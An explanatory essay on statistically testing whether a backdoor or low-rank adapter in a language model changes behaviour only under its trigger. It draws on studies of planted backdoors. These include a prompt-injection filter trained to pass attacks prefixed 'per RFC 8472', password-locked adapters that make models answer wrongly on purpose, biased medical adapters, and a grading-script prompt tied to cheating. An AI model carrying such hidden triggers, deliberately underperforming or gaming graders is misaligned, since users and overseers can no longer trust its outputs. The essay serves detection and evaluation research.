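# Measuring whether a small adapter changes behaviour only under a trigger

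## The claim and its parts

A large language model is a program that continues text, and what it writes depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. To change a finished model, developers often leave those weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added on top. The model without the adapter is the base model. Some adapters are meant to change behaviour only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, code or topic. The trigger brings out a target behaviour, and without it the model should behave as it did before. Security researchers call the hostile version a backdoor, but other people build such adapters openly, to study them or to add a skill that appears on request. In either case, the claim to test is that the adapter changes behaviour only under its trigger.

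### Low-rank adapters

The adapters at issue here are mostly low-rank adapters, or LoRAs, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap alternative to retraining a whole model. Much of a language model consists of weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. At each matrix W the model takes a list of numbers x, its internal representation of the text at that point, and multiplies it by W to get a new list. Ordinary retraining may alter every entry of W. A low-rank adapter leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA in place of W:

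output = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The designer sets r, the rank, far below d and k. Multiplying by A reduces the input x to r numbers, and multiplying by B turns those into a change in the output. Rank therefore counts the independent directions the adapter can use, r in the input and r in the output. Two inputs that A reduces to the same r numbers get the same addition, however much they differ otherwise.

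An adapter saves a lot of space because it holds r × (d + k) numbers, while the full matrix holds d × k. For OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used rank four to shrink the file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They also found that a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288.

Subtracting BA from the adapted weights gives back W, so anyone who has the adapter as a separate file can run the same prompt through the model with and without it. People who receive a model with the adapter already merged in can't make this comparison unless they can find the base model elsewhere.

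### An adapter that answers to a code

In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) made 48 adapters with known contents to try out a tool for interpreting a model's internals. The adapters are for Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. In 32 of them, the trigger is an everyday word. For example, after "Norway", the model produces "rage, hate, destroy". In the other 16, the trigger is a three-digit number. When a sentence ends by asking the reader to authenticate with "SEP code 864", the model continues with "briar rose, sleeping beauty, enchanted kingdom", though nothing in the sentence would lead the base model to mention a fairy tale.

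Each of these adapters has rank one and modifies a single matrix, the "up-projection" in layer 42. Because the rank is one, A is a row of 5,120 numbers, the read vector, and B is a column of 17,408 numbers, the write vector. Together they have 22,528 numbers, which take up 45 kilobytes at two bytes each. The matrix they modify has about 89 million entries, and the whole model has about 1.2 million weights for every number in the adapter. This design is extreme even among adapters of its kind. Goel and colleagues, whose earlier work is the source of the codes and fairy-tale topics, spread each of their weight changes over all 252 linear modules of a smaller model.

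At each position in the text, layer 42 receives a list x of 5,120 numbers. The adapter multiplies x entry by entry with the read vector and adds up the results to get a single number. It then multiplies the write vector by that number and adds the result to the output of the matrix. The better x lines up with the read vector, the larger the number and the more the output changes. De Schamphelaere and colleagues point out that the input sets only the size of the write, and the write vector alone determines the content.

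That is exactly true at the output of the modified matrix, but slightly less true one step later, where a gate that also depends on the input rescales each of the 17,408 entries before the result reaches the rest of the model. Across the 48 adapters, the resulting change at the trigger had an average cosine of 0.63 with the change the write vector would make on its own (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The surrounding text therefore somewhat affects the output, though the fairy tale still appears.

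Nothing in this design switches the adapter off. The read vector produces a single number, which is zero only when x is exactly perpendicular to that vector, and this practically never happens. The adapter therefore adds something, usually very little, at nearly every position of nearly every prompt, whether or not the prompt is about SEP codes. Adapters that stay out of the computation until a special token activates them are a different design. Here, "only under the trigger" has to be a claim about behaviour, meaning that without the trigger these small additions never add up to a different answer.

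### Four claims in one sentence

Somebody who says that this adapter changes the model only after code 864 is committed to all of the following:

1. After the code, the model writes about the fairy tale.
2. Without the code, it doesn't.
3. Everything else about the model stays as it was, including what it knows and how well it holds a conversation.
4. All this is true of every possible input, including those nobody has tried.

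The first part of the claim is that the adapter fires, meaning that it produces the target behaviour when the trigger is present. To measure this, the tester needs a population of prompts that contain the trigger and a rule for recognising the behaviour, for example that the continuation must include one of the three payload phrases. The firing rate is the share of those prompts that produce the behaviour. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) defines it as an expected value over a distribution of triggered prompts, so the rate depends on the distribution as well as the model. The same adapter can have one firing rate on sentences that end with the code and another on invoices that mention it halfway down. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so even a single prompt has its own rate, and the overall figure averages over prompts and repeated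 draws. The tester can estimate it by running a few hundred prompts, counting how many produce the behaviour, and attaching a margin of error. The sixteen code adapters fired on about 95% of trigger prompts kept out of their training.

An adapter can have a high firing rate without having a trigger at all. A model that recited Sleeping Beauty after every sentence would score 100%. Wang and colleagues make this point and also measure the leakage rate, which is how often the target behaviour occurs on prompts from which they have removed the trigger feature. The leakage rate is estimated in the same way as the firing rate, but the choice of prompts matters even more. Questions about cooking will probably give a leakage rate near zero for almost any adapter of this sort. Prompts that end in "SEP code 865" are a much harder test, so a report with only one leakage figure should specify which of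 these two kinds of prompt it comes from.

The claim that everything else stayed the same is broader because it covers more than one behaviour. In practice, testers choose several (scores on a knowledge exam, graded answers to ordinary chat questions, refusals of harmful requests) and compare the model with and without the adapter on each. Each comparison is a difference between two averages, so sampling can estimate it. Because a rank-one adapter adds a little almost everywhere, it is not sensible to expect a difference of exactly zero, and no finite sample could establish one anyway. The tester therefore has to state beforehand the largest difference that will still count as unchanged, which statisticians call the equivalence margin.

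A good firing rate is also weak evidence that a model has avoided this kind of damage. Wang and colleagues show two models that both exhibit their planted behaviour about 71% of the time, but only one answers ordinary questions normally, while the other starts repeating itself.

The claim about every possible input has a different logical form. It is true only if, for every input x without the trigger, the model with the adapter does not show the target behaviour and otherwise behaves like the base model, and for every x with the trigger, it shows the target behaviour. A single counterexample refutes the claim, and trials can prove it only if they cover every input. Somebody could try all 999 other three-digit codes in one fixed sentence in an afternoon. Trying every possible sentence as well is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10^50 different prompts that are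 just ten pieces long.

I think the universal claim differs from the leakage claim in more than strictness, and that even a leakage rate of zero would not establish it.

Suppose the adapter also changed behaviour when a prompt named one small Finnish village. A thousand ordinary prompts would almost certainly not include the village, so the measured leakage would be zero. That would be close to the true rate, but the universal claim that the adapter changes behaviour only under the trigger would still be false.

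### Two numbers inherited from image classifiers

The older literature on backdoors in image classifiers mostly reported two figures, clean accuracy and attack success rate. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) gave the usual definitions in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test samples that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered samples that it assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Both figures go back to *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign classifier to misread stop signs bearing a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, while its accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%. Their formal definition of the attacker's aim requires the output to differ from an honest model's on every input with the trigger, but for inputs without the trigger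 it requires only that accuracy, averaged over the user's own test images, stay above a threshold. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, still describe the two figures as the common way to evaluate such attacks, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines the same two for language models.

Attack success rate is the same measure as the firing rate, although *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) objects that the raw figure also counts errors the trigger did not cause. In a classifier, a backdoor that fires on an unmarked image usually produces a wrong label, so clean accuracy combines leakage with general damage. In a model that writes free text, clean accuracy is only weakly linked to leakage, since a stray fairy tale in a chat does not lower the model's score on a multiple-choice exam. Neither figure measures leakage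 on inputs that resemble the trigger or provides evidence about inputs outside the test set.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, planted a backdoor in a classifier of film reviews. Its trigger was a full sentence about seeing a film with friends at a nearby cinema. By the usual standard the trigger was precise, with clean accuracy of 93.41%, against 93.46% for a classifier with no backdoor, and an attack success rate of 96%. But the fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends" also set off the backdoor 94% of the time, and people often write similar things in film reviews.

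### Who needs the test

Model organisms are models with a planted behaviour, built so that researchers can try out methods of study on them. The researchers who build them know the trigger because they chose it. Their main problem is what they leave unmeasured. Wang and colleagues tabulated eleven earlier works of this kind. All eleven reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but only four fully reported a test of general knowledge, and none fully reported general chat ability. These omissions matter for the research itself because, in the collections Wang and colleagues re-examined, at least one interpretability tool worked better on models that had kept more of their ordinary abilities.

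A developer who wants a skill to appear only when triggered also knows the trigger. Adapters are attractive here because many can share one base model. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 fit in 354 gigabytes, whereas a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes. In their scheme, the operator swaps adapters in and out. If a trigger in the text is to replace that swapping, leakage becomes an everyday product fault, and the developer will care about it at least as much as about the trigger occasionally failing to work.

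Someone who has downloaded an adapter from a stranger is much worse off. Gu and colleagues describe this position for whole models, where the user takes one from an online repository, checks its accuracy on a test set, and accepts it if the score is high enough. A well-made backdoor is designed to pass that check. With an adapter, the user can at least compare against the base model and look for damage to ordinary behaviour. But the user can't estimate a firing rate without knowing what the trigger is, or whether there is one. This user wants to know whether any input at all sets off something unwelcome, which is the universal claim.

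## Showing that the trigger causes the change

A high firing rate doesn't show that the adapter produced the behaviour, because some trigger texts would produce it in any model. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) tested three chat models without any adapter and added an instruction to answer incorrectly. Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice science questions fell from 96% to 4% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 93% to 14% for Llama-3-8B, and from 88% to 6% for Mistral-7B. If that instruction were the trigger for an adapter that had no effect on Qwen, the adapter would still have a firing rate of 96% and a leakage rate of 4%.

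Many real triggers carry some meaning, so they can change a model's behaviour even without the adapter. A citation of a technical standard can make a request look official, and a patient's age may matter because a doctor can have good reason to treat a 23-year-old differently from a 70-year-old. Before attributing a change to the adapter, the tester has to check how the model responds to the same text without it.

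### Four cells

The tester runs the same prompts through the model with the adapter and through a comparison model, once with the trigger and once without. This gives four rates for the target behaviour. Call them A₁ and A₀ for the adapter with and without the trigger, and C₁ and C₀ for the comparison model. The effect is the difference of the two differences:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

The first bracket measures how much the trigger changes the model with the adapter, and the second measures how much the same text changes the comparison model. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the change that needs both the adapter and the trigger. Economists call this a difference in differences, and statisticians call it an interaction.

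Measuring A₀ rules out an adapter that produces the behaviour all the time. Measuring C₁ reveals whether the trigger works on any model, as the instruction to answer incorrectly does. With the useless adapter on Qwen, both brackets are 92 points, so the effect is zero. Interpreting C₁ requires C₀, because a comparison model that shows the behaviour on 30% of triggered prompts may show it on 30% of all prompts.

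An evaluator can compare the adapter with the base model or with a clean adapter, which has had the same training except for the link between trigger and behaviour. Someone who has downloaded an adapter will usually have only the base model. But if the adapter also teaches a task, the base model may react differently to the trigger text because it never learned that task. A clean adapter has also learned the task, so it is the better comparison for a claim about the trigger.

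### A filter with a password

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a single-author preprint, gives figures for all four cells. Lelle trained rank-16 adapters on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights, to detect prompt injection, which is text meant to make a language model ignore its instructions. The adapters label each prompt INJECTION or BENIGN. The clean adapter learned from 546 correctly labelled prompts. The triggered adapter learned from the same prompts plus 50 injections that opened with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labelled BENIGN. RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards. Anyone who knows the phrase can use it to get an attack past the triggered adapter.

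The test set has 60 injections that neither adapter saw in training. Lelle ran each one with and without the phrase in front. An error means failing to flag an injection.

| | Errors with the phrase | Errors without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered adapter | 60 of 60 (100%) | 6 of 60 (10.0%) | +90.0 points |
| Clean adapter | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 5 of 60 (8.3%) | −6.7 points |

The effect is 90.0 − (−6.7) = 96.7 points. It is larger than the 90-point increase in the triggered adapter alone because the phrase slightly lowers errors in the clean adapter. That decrease is weak evidence by itself because it amounts to only four prompts. Even if exactly four prompts changed, all in the same direction, chance would produce that agreement one time in eight. The large increase is not subject to the same doubt, since 60 errors in 60 trials give a 95% confidence interval of 94% to 100% for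 the error rate.

Lelle let the model write at most five tokens (word pieces) and counted a reply with neither label as wrong. With the phrase in front, such a reply therefore counts as a successful attack. This makes sense for somebody running a filter, since an unreadable answer doesn't stop an attack. For the causal claim, however, the rule doesn't distinguish a phrase that makes the model answer BENIGN from one that merely breaks its output. Counting unreadable replies separately would fix this. In a later test of many opening phrases, Lelle describes counting only replies labelled BENIGN. The rate for the trained phrase was still 100%, so broken output probably explains little of the result.

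The effect can also mislead if a report gives it without the four cells. Another of Lelle's adapters had only five mislabelled injections in its training data. On 60 injections, it made no errors with the phrase and two without it, so the trigger never worked. The formula still gives an effect of (0 − 3.3) − (1.7 − 8.3) = +3.3 points.

### Pairs, placebos and judges

Lelle's test prompts form matched pairs, because every injection appears both with and without the phrase. An injection that is hard to recognise is hard in both versions, so the difficulty cancels out. Pairing also lets the tester count the pairs in which the label changed, which is more informative than comparing two averages.

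The prompt with the trigger is also longer than the one without it, and it opens with text unrelated to the rest. A placebo, which is an unrelated string of the same length in the same position, controls for these differences. The trigger should have a larger effect than the placebo, as well as a larger effect than adding nothing.

Lelle's tests include a near-placebo, though it isn't matched for length. The triggered adapter labelled 3% of injections BENIGN when they followed meaningless strings of rare words, and 1% when they followed plain claims of authority. Both figures are below the 10.0% error rate with nothing in front. The clean adapter's rate was also close to zero with every kind of opening phrase. Putting almost anything in front of an injection therefore seems to make these filters more likely to flag it, which would explain the clean adapter's four prompts. Some of the drop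 may come from the scoring, if unreadable replies count as errors in one test but not the other. With the rare words as the baseline, the effect is (100 − 3) − (0 − 0), or 97 points, almost the same as before.

A placebo can mislead if it accidentally contains part of the trigger. When Lelle repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, one of the five rare-word strings, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", got 85% and 90% of injections past two of the adapters, while the other four did almost nothing. Llama's tokeniser splits "perfunctory" so that it begins with the token "per", as the trigger phrase does. If this string had been the only placebo, the trigger would have looked barely better than nonsense. It is safer to use several placebos and check that they share no tokens with the trigger.

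The text around the trigger has to differ from the training prompts. If the test reuses those prompts, a high rate of the triggered behaviour may only show that the model has memorised them. New surrounding text is enough when the trigger is a fixed string. If the trigger is a topic or a kind of person, the test also needs new ways of expressing it, or it may only measure a reaction to one phrase that was common in the training data.

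Lelle's labels need no judgement, but when the target behaviour is a matter of tone or harmfulness, as it often is, a person or another language model has to grade the replies. A judge who sees the trigger may expect the behaviour and therefore find it, so the tester should shuffle the replies from all four cells together and hide the prompts. If the trigger is a name, the tester should also remove it from the replies, because a judge who reads "Hello Michael" can tell which cell the reply came from. A lenient judge inflates all four rates, but the subtraction removes most of that error if the leniency is the same in each cell.

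### Seeds

Everything so far concerns one particular adapter, so the prompts are the sample, and more prompts give a more precise answer. A claim that a training method produces triggered adapters also covers adapters that haven't been trained yet, so testing it requires a sample of separate training runs. Each run starts from its own seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. Each run counts as one observation of the method, however many prompts are used to test the resulting adapter.

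The worked example comes from one seed. Lelle also trained three adapters, each with a different seed, at several smaller numbers of mislabelled injections, and their firing rates sometimes varied widely. With 22 mislabelled injections, the mean firing rate was 68.9%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points across seeds. The mean was 91.7% with 23 injections (standard deviation 2.4 points) and 93.9% with 24 (6.4 points). With 25, all three rank-32 adapters fired every time, while the three rank-8 adapters fired on 52% to 55% of prompts. Lelle's comparison of ranks gives a mean of 100% across seeds for rank 16 with 25 injections, but that figure is based on a single run and an extrapolation from the results at 23 and 24.

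Lelle attributes the spread to differences in which injections the seed selected for mislabelling. This may be right, but the same seed also sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data. Separating the three effects would take runs that change one and hold the other two fixed.

The three Llama adapters show how much the margin of error shrinks when prompts are counted as if they were seeds. In Lelle's first evaluation, the adapters fired on 30%, 97% and 90% of the 60 injections. After a re-evaluation, Lelle gives their mean as 70.6% with a standard deviation of 31.2 points. The 95% margin of error is about 7 points if the results are treated as 180 independent trials, but more than 75 points if they are treated as three adapters, so three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the average. The re-evaluation adds further uncertainty, because one adapter's rate was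 90.0% in one evaluation and 71.7% in the other. Lelle attributes the gaps between evaluations to one to three prompts, but this gap is eleven prompts out of 60.

### Triggers that mean something

"RFC 8472" is irrelevant to whether a text is an attack, but patient characteristics are harder to test because they can change the right answer. Wang and colleagues used rank-16 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B to build model organisms that give biased answers to multiple-choice medical questions. If the patient is a woman, the adapter should favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis. If the patient is 19, 23 or 28 years old, it should favour aggressive treatment. If the patient is Asian, it should favour a low-intensity medication or dose.

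For each bias there are 50 test vignettes with the patient feature and 50 without. Wang and colleagues describe the two sets as differing only in that feature, but they drew the 50 items at random from each pool, so some vignettes may not have an exact match in the other set. The table gives the share of biased answers for the base model and for adapters trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The adapter figures are averages over several training settings, and the last column is calculated by subtraction.

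| Bias | Base model, with / without feature | DPO adapters, with / without feature | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 29.6% / 22.8% | 62.7% / 33.7% | 22.2 points |
| Race | 25.6% / 24.4% | 64.7% / 26.0% | 37.5 points |
| Gender | 4.4% / 2.4% | 85.7% / 2.3% | 81.4 points |

A good part of what the age adapters learned is a general preference for aggressive treatment. They raised the rate of aggressive recommendations by 33 points for young patients, but also by 11 points, about a third as much, for older ones. The gender adapters show almost no such general preference. The age adapters' rate with the feature is nearly as high as that of the race adapters, but part of it was already present in the base model, which recommended aggressive treatment somewhat more often for the young patients, either because they could tolerate it or because the two sets of vignettes differ in other ways.

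Wang and colleagues used cut-offs to decide which adapters had learned their bias properly. For age and race, the rate had to be at least 60% with the feature and at most 30% without it. For gender, the cut-offs were 75% and 5%. Of 603 candidates, 163 passed. Since 50 vignettes give a standard error of about seven points, some of the 163 will have passed by luck, and the measured rates of the 163 will on average be too favourable. Measuring a selected adapter again on fresh vignettes would correct this. The averages in the table are not affected because they include the adapters that failed.

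These experiments also show that results can depend heavily on how unreadable answers are counted. In one variant of the race training, 70% of responses contained no usable answer, and Wang and colleagues report a biased-answer rate of 17%. Under Lelle's rule, the unusable responses would have counted as successes, and the adapter would have seemed to work.

### A behaviour that ignores its trigger

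An adapter may learn a behaviour without tying it to the trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for the language model Qwen3-8B on requests to name a bird. The training answers were bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America*, obsolete ones if the request began with the name Michael and ones still in use if it began with James or Alice. Training on the obsolete names can make a model adopt a 19th-century persona on other subjects, so Clarke and colleagues asked ten general questions and had a language model judge whether each reply showed the persona.

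The outcome depended on the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights during training. With AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, the persona appeared on 16.0% to 80.5% of prompts containing "Michael" across three runs, and on at most 5.0% of prompts with other names or no name. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not adapt step sizes, it appeared on an average of 8.8% of prompts with "Michael" and 10.1% without, over six runs. Reporting only the rate with "Michael" would make the SGD adapters look weakly triggered, even though the name made no difference.

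Still, 8.8% is low, and this isn't strong evidence that SGD spreads the persona to every prompt. Clarke and colleagues found that their judge was lenient, and they don't rule out that the SGD runs were too short. Their much clearer case is a small image classifier, which they retrained in full, without an adapter. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in one corner and labelled them 7. Afterwards, the network almost always classified new digits from 0 to 4 as 7 when they had the patch, but it also classified 83.5% of the same digits as 7 without it. The patch therefore raised the rate by at most 16.5 points, which the firing rate alone would not show. When the training data also included correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the network stopped misclassifying unpatched digits as 7.

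Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. They model the amount of the trait in a response as a contribution from the task plus a contribution from the trigger:

trait = b_task × u + b_trigger × v + noise

Here u is the strength of the task in the prompt and v is the strength of the trigger. If every example with the trait contains both, the data determine only their combined contribution, and any split between the two fits equally well. The regression also penalises large coefficients, and Clarke and colleagues assume that the task affects the model's internal state much more than a name does. The fit with the smallest penalty then attributes the trait to the task. Adding examples of the same task with neither the trigger nor the trait removes the ambiguity. A tester who tries only triggered prompts lacks this comparison and can't separate the two contributions either.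 The regression is at best a partial explanation. It leaves out the optimiser, and it predicts that examples with the trigger can never teach the trait by themselves, whereas 50,000 of them did so in Gemma-3-4b, another small model.

In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers in response to requests that mentioned Michael. They then trained a second copy of the model, the student, on 5,000 of these lists and 100,000 ordinary ones. The lists contain no German, yet the student answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. To test whether the name was responsible, they trained students in nine settings on the same kind of data with all names deleted from the requests. None of these students ever answered in German, though in some of the settings the rate had been above 90% with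 the names left in. This comparison is unusually close because only the names were removed. Lelle's clean adapter differs from the triggered one in two ways, since it saw neither the trigger phrase nor the mislabelled injections.

Clarke and colleagues also tested a trigger that might change behaviour even without training: a system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) telling the model that its only goal is to pass a grading script. They trained a model on examples of cheating under this prompt, mixed with normal answers under an ordinary one. When a fifth of the examples showed cheating, the trained model gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 15.7% of the time under the grading prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary prompt. The untrained model's rate under the grading prompt was 4.3%, so the prompt alone does not account for the change. The 15.7% is probably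 somewhat too high, because they report each run at the point in training where its rate under the trigger was highest. Choosing the stopping point beforehand, or measuring again on new questions, would avoid this.

### When the trigger restores normal behaviour

The definition of a trigger is somewhat hard to apply to password-locked adapters. To study how to recover an ability that a model hides, Tan and colleagues used adapters that make a model answer multiple-choice questions incorrectly unless the prompt contains a password. These are the models' accuracies on the 100 science questions. The last column is for the same models with no adapter and an honest prompt.

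| Model | Adapter, no password | Adapter, password | No adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 89% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 91% | 88% |

Guessing among four options would give about 25% accuracy, so a score near zero means that the locked model still distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones and avoids it.

The effect shows that the password matters, but not whether the adapter changed the model's behaviour with the password or without it. If the password is the trigger and correct answers are the target behaviour, Qwen's adapter has a firing rate of 94% and a leakage rate of zero, and looks like it adds a skill on request. The trigger could equally well be the absence of the password, with wrong answers as the target behaviour, which gives a firing rate of 100% and a leakage rate of 6%. Both descriptions give a difference of 94 points,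 and if the password does nothing to the model without the adapter, both also give an effect of 94 points.

Comparing Qwen's scores with and without the adapter, both when the password is present and when it is missing, shows what triggers the change. The adapter lowers the score by 2 points when the password is present and by 96 points when it is missing. If a trigger is the feature that switches the changed behaviour on, then the trigger here is the absence of the password. Almost no one would normally include the password in a prompt, so an adapter that changes behaviour "only under its trigger" would change it on nearly every normal prompt. A user who could compare the adapter with the base model would notice the change within the first few questions, but a user without the base model might just conclude that the model is bad at science.

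## How often the behaviour appears without the trigger

The leakage rate, A₀ in the four cells, is an average over prompts without the trigger. If these prompts come from some source D, then

leakage rate on D = average, over prompts x from D, of P(target behaviour | x)

Reports of a leakage rate should therefore always name the prompt set. The sixteen code adapters built by De Schamphelaere and colleagues showed the behaviour on 183 of 192 prompts with the right code. They also showed it on 0 of 576 prompts with random codes, 3 of 2,880 (0.1%) with the other adapters' codes, and 26 of 576 (4.5%) with codes one digit off. The combined rate for the three control sets is 29 in 4,032, or 0.7%, but that figure mostly reflects the choice to test five times as many prompts with other adapters' codes as with either of the other kinds. With equal numbers of each kind, it would have been 1.5%.

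These control prompts are also fairly close to the training data. The sentences were new, but training had used all three kinds of wrong code as negative examples, with the base model's own continuation as the correct answer. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the adapter responds to kinds of numbers that were not in training, such as a four-digit PIN.

### When nothing fires

A count of zero still leaves room for leakage. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent draws from D, the chance of seeing no firings in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

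(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above the upper bound, there would have been a more than 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n trials without the trigger. The bound is close to 3/n unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Prompts tested, none firing | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
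| 576 | 0.52% | 0.52% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The behaviour appeared in none of the 576 prompts with random codes, which puts an upper bound of about 0.5% on the leakage rate for such prompts. This isn't evidence that random codes are safer than the other adapters' codes, since a true rate of 0.1% would give no firings in 576 prompts more than half the time.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, which they may not be. De Schamphelaere and colleagues kept twelve hand-written sentences for testing, and each adapter had 36 random-code prompts, so these were presumably the same twelve sentences with three codes each. If a leak depends mainly on the sentence, the 36 prompts provide little more information than twelve would, and the bound for one adapter rises from 8% to as much as 22%. The bound also limits only how common leaks are in D, so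 it provides almost no information about rare inputs.

### Sixteen adapters or one

The 0.5% bound applies to the average of the sixteen adapters. The bound for any single adapter is 8%, because each was tested on only 36 prompts. The two bounds are consistent. If one adapter leaked on 8% of random-code prompts and the other fifteen never did, the average would be 0.5%, and there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no leaks in all 576 prompts.

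De Schamphelaere and colleagues report counts for each of the 32 word adapters. Together, they fired on 125 of 128 triggered prompts (97.7%) and on 38 of 1,920 control sentences (2.0%). Each adapter had 60 control sentences. Fifteen adapters fired on none of theirs, and the adapter for "compass" fired on six.

Some of this spread is luck, but probably not all of it. If every adapter had the same 2% rate, about ten of the 32 would have shown no firings, and the chance of any adapter reaching six firings would be about 4%. The 95% interval for the "compass" adapter's rate runs from 4% to 21%, so a user of that adapter would be wrong to rely on the 2% average.

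The 32 adapters also come from two batches, which leaked at different rates. The first sixteen fired on 8 of 960 control sentences (0.8%) and the second sixteen on 30 of 960 (3.1%). The second batch had twice as much training data, which may have strengthened the behaviour everywhere. The way De Schamphelaere and colleagues chose the final version of each adapter may also have made the first batch look better. From the versions saved during training, they kept the one that scored best on a formula that rewards firing under the trigger and subtracts twice the rate of firing on controls. They used separate validation sentences to choose the second batch, but their account of the first is inconsistent. They say in one paragraph that they chose using the test sentences, and in another that no test sentence played a part in the choice. If they did use the test sentences, the 0.8% is too low.

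The firing rate of a single word adapter is even less certain, because each had only four triggered test prompts. Twenty-nine of the 32 adapters fired on all four. By the same reasoning as before, the lower bound on the firing rate of each of these is 0.47 (from p⁴ = 0.05), so an adapter that fires less than half the time could still fire on all four prompts. Most of the adapters can't have a rate that low, since an adapter with a 50% rate would fire on all four only one time in sixteen. But the pooled rate of 97.7% doesn't rule it out for any particular adapter.

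Each code adapter was tested on twelve triggered prompts, which is better, but the 95.3% average leaves out a code that failed. Code 988 worked on at most ten of its twelve prompts in each of three training runs, so De Schamphelaere and colleagues replaced it with 627 for the same topic. A developer who picks a code at random should therefore expect a rate slightly below the average.

### When the trigger is rare

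A leakage rate of 2% sounds small next to a firing rate of 97.7%. Whether it is small in practice depends on how often the trigger occurs. Let π be the share of all prompts that contain the trigger, F the firing rate and L the leakage rate. Then

share of firings that come from triggered prompts = πF / (πF + (1 − π)L)

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. Out of a million prompts, 100 contain it, and about 98 of these produce the behaviour. At a leakage rate of 2%, about 20,000 of the other 999,900 prompts also produce it. So only about one in 200 of the prompts that produce the behaviour contains the trigger.

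Someone might look for an unknown trigger by collecting strange outputs and checking what their prompts have in common. At these rates, 199 of every 200 prompts collected would not contain the trigger. The rates also matter to a developer who wants a skill to appear on request, because nearly all of its appearances would be unrequested.

Leakage would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one prompt in 10,000, for half of the firings to come from triggered prompts, because that is how often the trigger appears. Showing that leakage is that low would take about 31,000 control prompts with no firings. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used 60 for each word adapter, which was reasonable for testing an interpretability tool but far too few to show leakage this low.

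The L in the formula has to be the leakage rate on the prompts that users send. The 2% comes from control sentences, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues don't specify what those sentences contain. In the training data, a third of the sentences without an adapter's own trigger contained another adapter's trigger word. If the control sentences have the same mix, about 20 of each adapter's 60 contain another adapter's trigger word. They would then be a harder test than ordinary traffic, and the one-in-200 figure would be too pessimistic.

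### A thousand ordinary prompts

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used many more control prompts in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built model organisms by retraining all the weights of two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, rather than by training adapters, but the measurement is the same. Each organism has one of three quirks: it gives false facts about baking cakes, favours Italian dishes when discussing food, or brings up submarines when discussing military topics. They tested each organism on 435 prompts about the trigger topic and 1,000 general chat prompts, and a language model judged the replies.

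In Szablewski and colleagues' main results, the organisms showed the quirk on 0.14% of control prompts on average and on 1.0% at most. The rate for the untrained models was 0.02%, or one reply in 6,000, so the judge gives few false positives. When Szablewski and colleagues put the quirk in a prompt instruction and left the weights unchanged, leakage was much higher, up to 12.5%. With such an instruction, Gemma favoured Italian food on 16.1% of food prompts and 6.4% of control prompts.

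The 1,000 prompts were an undemanding test for two reasons. First, Szablewski and colleagues had a language model remove every prompt on the trigger topic, and most of the remaining general prompts are probably unrelated to it. Questions about merchant shipping would test the submarine organism much harder. Second, the definitions of the quirks include the topic. A reply counts as showing the submarine quirk only if it has both a military setting and a submarine. If the organism mentioned submarines in a conversation about gardening, the reply wouldn't count unless it also brought in the military. Likewise, a false fact about baking cakes can only occur in a reply that discusses baking cakes. Low leakage on other topics is therefore partly built into the scoring, and counting any mention of a submarine would better test whether the quirk has spread.

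A Gemma organism trained on synthetic documents that favour Italian food has a leakage rate of 1.0%, half that of the word adapters, but it is less selective. It shows the quirk on only 11.7% of food prompts, so its firing rate is about 12 times its leakage rate, compared with about 49 times for the word adapters. For a given trigger frequency, this ratio determines the result of the base-rate formula, so a leakage rate is hard to interpret without the firing rate.

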